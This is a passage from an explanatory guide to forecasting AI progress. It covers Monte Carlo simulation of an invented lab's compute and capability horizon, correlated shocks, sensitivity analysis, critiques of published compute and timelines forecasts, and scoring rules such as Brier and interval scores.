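| Doubling time of the horizon | 7 months | 7 × ln 2.8 ÷ ln 2.28 = 8.75 months |
| Horizon after two years, starting from 16 hours | 172 hours | 107 hours |

The lab is missing about a third of its planned capacity. If capacity doubles every year, this puts it only log₂ 1.5 = 0.58 years, or about seven months, behind plan. Its compute is less than five months behind, because chips also become more efficient over time. Both figures assume that growth continues at the planned rate. If whatever stopped the missing sites also slows the next ones, the lab will fall further behind.

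### Delays that hit many sites at once

The 5.3 GW is an average, and the range around it depends on whether the sites succeed or fail together. Suppose the 6 GW consists of twelve 0.5 GW projects, six firm and six speculative. If each succeeds or fails independently, bad luck at one site tends to cancel out good luck at another.

But a credit squeeze, a shortage of transformers or a decision like the Texas grid operator's halt to new data centre connections can delay many sites in the same year. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance of such a shock. If it happens, 45% of firm projects and 5% of speculative ones open on time. If it doesn't, 95% of firm projects and 30% of speculative ones do. The average rates are still 85% and 25%.

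| | Independent projects | With a possible shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| Expected capacity | 5.3 GW | 5.3 GW |
| 90% interval | 4.0–6.5 GW | 3.0–6.5 GW |
| Chance of less than 4 GW | 1% | 13% |
| Chance of the full 8 GW | Less than 0.1% | Less than 0.1% |

The shock makes a very bad result about twelve times as likely without changing the average. Spreading the plan over more sites doesn't reduce this risk much. With 120 independent projects of 50 MW, the 90% interval would shrink to about 4.9 to 5.7 GW, but with the shared shock there would still be a one-in-five chance of ending up near 3.5 GW.

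The last row also shows that a forecast beginning "if 8 GW is built" may rest on an unlikely condition, because on these assumptions the lab almost never reaches 8 GW. A forecaster who thinks an investment boom could get even the speculative sites built should add a boom as a second kind of shock.

Other inputs can be correlated too. When Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's compute from press reports of its cloud spending, it assumed a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in the 2024 and 2025 figures. A definition that made one year's figure too high would probably make the other too high as well.

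### Monte Carlo simulation

With six layers, working out every combination by hand is impractical. Monte Carlo simulation uses random draws instead:

1. Give each input a distribution, meaning a range and how likely each part of it is.
2. Draw one value for each input, drawing correlated inputs together.
3. Run the whole calculation with those values and record the result.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.
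5. Sort the results. The middle one is the median, and 90% of them lie between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

For the invented lab, capacity comes from the shared-shock case. The other inputs have these 90% ranges:

- Compute per watt could turn out higher or lower than expected by a factor of 1.3.
- The share of compute that goes to R&D could rise or fall by a factor of 1.5.
- Each doubling of R&D compute lengthens the horizon by 0.75 to 1.55 doublings. The central value is 1.15, which follows from the past growth rates of horizon and compute.
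- Model error could make the final horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.

Each draw then gives:

*horizon = 16 hours × (growth in R&D compute)^(horizon doublings per compute doubling) × model error*

Three possible draws look like this:

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared shock | No | Yes | No |
| Capacity after two years | 5.5 GW | 3.5 GW | 6.5 GW |
| Growth in power | 2.75 times | 1.75 times | 3.25 times |
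| Gain in compute per watt | 1.76 times | 2.1 times | 1.9 times |
| Change in R&D share | 1.3 times | 0.8 times | 1.2 times |
| Growth in R&D compute | 6.3 times | 2.9 times | 7.4 times |
| Horizon doublings per compute doubling | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Model error | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Horizon after two years | 80 hours | 78 hours | 195 hours |

In the first two draws the horizons are almost the same, although the lab has 5.5 GW in one and 3.5 GW in the other. Over many draws, the median horizon is about 100 hours and the 90% interval runs from about 31 to 350 hours. The chance of reaching a working month (167 hours) is about 26%. With capacity fixed at 8 GW, the chance is about 50%, so quoting that conditional figure as the forecast would nearly double the probability.

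Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 came from a simulation like this. OpenAI had apparently rounded its 1.9 GW figure to the nearest 0.1 GW, so Epoch AI let the true figure vary by up to 50 MW either way. It gave a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power and a 10% chance that it meant facility power. It also varied the delay between Nvidia selling a chip and OpenAI using it, from about half a quarter to two quarters, because a longer delay means an older mix of chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) acknowledges that some of these ranges involve guesswork.

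### Finding the layer that matters most

A forecaster can measure how much an input contributes to the uncertainty by fixing the input at its median, rerunning the simulation and seeing how much the variance of the results (the square of their standard deviation) falls. The table uses the variance of the number of times the horizon doubles.

| Layer | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Completion and delay | 15% |
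| Conversion | 6% |
| Division | 15% |
| Link to capability | 29% |
| Model error | 33% |
| Combinations of layers | 2% |

The top of the interval for the horizon is about eleven times the bottom. Knowing exactly how much capacity would open would reduce that ratio only to about nine. Removing the uncertainty about the link and the model would reduce it to about four. These figures come from invented ranges, but AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) similarly attributes most of its uncertainty about timelines to how much capability a given amount of compute provides.

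The main source of uncertainty also depends on what is being forecast. For the lab's total compute, the last two layers don't matter and capacity becomes the main uncertainty. For its largest training run, the main uncertainty would probably be division, because labs can change that run's share of compute sharply from one year to the next.

A forecaster can also change one input and see how far the result moves. When Epoch AI raised the share of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in Anthropic's fleet from 20% to 80%, its estimate fell by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100-equivalents, so spending weeks on a better figure for that share would have been a poor use of time.

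### The forecast of model counts

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models developers will have trained above certain amounts of compute. Governments care about this number because the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

The forecast starts with a projection of the world's total AI compute. It assigns 40% of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. It then divides the training compute among larger and smaller models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The simulation runs 1,000 times, each time with new values for the growth of compute, the largest model's share of training compute, and how strongly the rest is concentrated in big models.

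| Models by the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% interval) | Above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning's intervals are probably too narrow. They had two estimates of annual compute growth, 6.3 times from past training runs and 3.4 times from AI 2027's compute forecast. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which produced an average of 4.1, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 90% of the simulated growth rates therefore lie between 3.3 and 4.9, and almost none reach 6.3. Using 3.4 in three-quarters of the runs and 6.3 in the rest would have preserved the disagreement between the two estimates in the result. They do publish results for other weightings.

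Their check against past data is also weaker than it looks. Every count they tested from 2020 to 2023 fell inside the model's 90% intervals, but they had fitted the model to data that included those years. As Kumar and Manning point out, the intervals also don't allow for AI models missing from Epoch AI's database, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high.

Epoch AI's three scenarios for the start of 2027 gave 10 to 80 models above 10^26 FLOP, compared with Kumar and Manning's 12 to 38. The range is wider partly because the scenarios assume very different levels of investment. Epoch AI also checked whether the world could power all the projected training runs. In the middle and aggressive scenarios it couldn't, so Epoch AI lowered its investment assumptions. A simulation with independent inputs can easily produce impossible combinations, and adding up the power they would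 need is a simple way to catch them.

### When the model itself is wrong

In December 2025 the developers of the AI Futures simulation moved their median date for full coding automation three to five years later than in their AI 2027 model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, changes to the model mattered more than new evidence. The five-year version of the shift breaks down roughly as follows:

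| Change | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI doing research before coding is automated | 2 years later |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizon | 1 year later |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year later |
| Adding the compute that experiments need | 1 year later |

Part of the first change came from fixing a bug. The old model's developers had also assumed, without noticing, that better methods don't get harder to find. Wider ranges on the old model's inputs wouldn't have covered these mistakes, because no input represented them. A forecaster has to allow for model error separately, after the simulation has run.

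Lifland did this with the old model, giving a personal forecast of 2030 when the model's median was December 2028. Lifland now thinks 2030 looks like the better estimate. In the mid-2026 update, the model gave a 70% chance of full coding automation by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Another of the model's developers thought this was too confident and lowered the chances to 60% and 80%.

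Revisions can move a forecast earlier or later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, had moved the median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Uncertainty tends to grow when a forecast moves later. According to AI Futures Project, this is because compute and staff are expected to grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the later dates over a longer period.

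Thomas Kwa's simpler version of the simulation tests how much the result depends on the model's complexity. The original has 33 parameters, and changing just one of them, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets, can move the date of coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model has eight parameters and leaves out time horizon. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa varies each parameter while drawing the others at random. The parameters that matter most are how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much AI has to improve to automate more of the research. The others have modest effects.

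Kwa draws the parameters independently, mostly from triangular distributions, which have a lowest, a highest and a most likely value. A date after 2036 requires slow values for both of the important parameters, which independent draws rarely produce. If a common cause could make both slow, late dates would be more likely than in the simulation. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours, puts little weight on exact dates and doubts that anyone could test it on earlier years, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

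### AI 2027's compute forecast against 2026

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which supports the AI 2027 scenario, can now be checked. Dean considers its sections on chip production and ownership fairly independent of the scenario, but the sections on how a leading lab uses its compute depend much more on the rapid progress the scenario describes.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast, April 2025 | What happened |
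|---|---|---|
| World's AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
| World's AI chips, end of 2026 | 40 million | Heading for about 50 million sold |
| Power needed by AI data centres, end of 2026 | 29 GW | About 44 GW, with a range of 26 to 68 |
| Leading lab's average compute in 2025 | 1 million H100-equivalents | About 0.9 million (OpenAI) |
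| Leading lab's average compute in 2026 | 4 million | About 3.8 million, if OpenAI's compute quadruples again |
| Leading lab's compute spending in 2026 | $30 billion | About $50 billion planned (OpenAI) |
| Largest training run by early 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 known, perhaps 10^27 |

The 50 million figure assumes that the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold in 2026, matching the recent growth rate of compute capacity reported in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The power figure is scaled up from the sites in Epoch AI's database, which hold an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's yearly averages assume steady growth between year-end estimates.

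Dean's forecast of supply was good, and if anything too low. The gap between 40 and 50 million chips is within the measurement error, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates an uncertainty of a factor of about 1.5 either way. The forecast of the leading lab's compute was also close, although OpenAI's figure for 2026 is still partly a projection.

The forecast of the largest training run was four to eight times too high. The largest known run is still xAI's Grok 4, according to Epoch AI. *My picture of the present in AI* gives about 10^27 FLOP as a reasonable estimate for Anthropic's Mythos, based on what a 300 MW site could do in three months. Dean had assumed that a leading lab would spend 40% of its compute on training runs, and described the whole breakdown as "a best guess not an informed forecast". So the supply forecast held up, and the large error came from how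 labs divided their compute.

In mid-2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put overall progress at 70 to 90% of AI 2027's pace, so the error in training runs didn't make progress four to eight times slower. Labs found other ways to improve their models, which is another reason to treat the link between training compute and capability as very uncertain.

### Combining the forecast with a trend line

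Trend extrapolation gives the invented lab a different answer. If the horizon keeps doubling every 7 months, it will reach 172 hours in two years, so the chance of passing 167 hours is about 50%. The simulation gave 26%. A forecaster who trusts the two methods equally can average the probabilities:

*0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 26% = 38%*

Averaging probabilities is better than averaging the two growth rates and simulating from the result, because the second approach would remove the disagreement between the methods, as it did in Kumar and Manning's forecast.

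The weight each method deserves depends on how far ahead the forecast is. Over the next six to twelve months, the trend line should get most of the weight, perhaps three-quarters, because a change in building plans has little time to take effect. Two or three years ahead, equal weights are reasonable, but the forecast from plans should get more than half if the plans imply a large change in compute growth. These weights are judgements, since neither method has a long enough record at that distance to calculate them.

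Agreement between forecasting methods is reassuring only if the methods could have disagreed. The mid-2026 AI Futures forecast combines three ways of estimating when AI will automate coding, based on time horizon, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo found that all three gave nearly the same date and became somewhat more confident. But Kokotajlo had chosen the inputs for all three, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the developers may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if three separate teams had made the estimates.

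### Expert panels and forecasting platforms

Other people's judgement can help with inputs that have little data. Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff for a median and an 80% range for two inputs to its model counts: investment in the largest training run in 2028, and the number of models close to that size in 2027. Its chosen scenarios roughly matched the average answer. Asking outsiders would have been a stronger check, because colleagues rely on much of the same data.

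Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the AI Digest's 2025 survey, which had a larger panel. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. According to AI Futures Project, they also predicted about half of the leading AI companies' actual combined revenue. Because the panel overestimated the test score and underestimated revenue, no single correction would have fixed both forecasts.

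Forecasting platforms collect probabilities from many people and score them later. Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025) asks for one of the inputs directly, although nobody had answered by October 2025. A platform can also ask conditional questions in pairs, such as whether the lab's models will reach a one-month horizon if there is a credit squeeze, and whether they will if there isn't. Together with the chance of a squeeze, the answers give an unconditional forecast. For the invented lab:

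*0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 8% = 26%*

The difference between the two answers doesn't measure the effect of the squeeze itself. Lenders may pull back because AI has disappointed them, in which case the horizon would have grown slowly even with plenty of credit.

### Scoring the forecast afterwards

A forecast must be precise before it can be scored. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 was too loose, so Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to define it clearly enough to be proved true or false. The post gives the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true under that definition. It also says it would have been better if Anthropic had made predictions for earlier dates, which could have been checked along the way.

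For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score, where lower is better:

*Brier score = (probability − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave the invented lab a 26% chance of reaching a one-month horizon scores 0.07 if the lab falls short and 0.55 if it succeeds. One who gave 50% scores 0.25 either way. One result proves little, so forecasters compare averages over many questions.

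For a 90% interval, a common score is:

*interval score = width + 20 × distance by which the result falls outside*

Lower scores are again better. If the lab ends up with 5.5 GW, the narrow interval of 4.0–6.5 GW scores 2.5 and the wider one of 3.0–6.5 GW scores 3.5. If a credit squeeze leaves it with 3.0 GW, the narrow interval scores 22.5 and the wider one still scores 3.5. Forecasters who ignore shared shocks therefore score slightly better in most years and much worse occasionally. For quantities that can vary by factors of ten, such as training compute, forecasters should score the logarithm.

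A detailed scenario can get a pace score, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted. The score depends a lot on how the scorer combines the individual results. For AI 2027's predictions for 2025, AI Futures Project got 0.58 to 0.66 when it averaged over categories, but 0.75 when it averaged over all 15 predictions. Seven of the 15 were about compute, where the forecast had done well.

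Some outcomes are hard to measure even afterwards. Developers often don't disclose training compute, so Epoch AI looks for models that score as well as ones known to have used more than 10^25 FLOP, and it sometimes can't estimate their compute directly. The final count of models above that threshold will therefore be uncertain too. Results can also be correlated. If one transformer shortage delays ten sites, a forecaster who predicted none of the delays has made roughly one mistake.

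A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. A forecast for the invented lab that begins "if 8 GW is built" will almost never be scored, so its author risks almost nothing. "If at least 5.5 GW is running" would be a better condition, because it has a 63% chance in the simulation.
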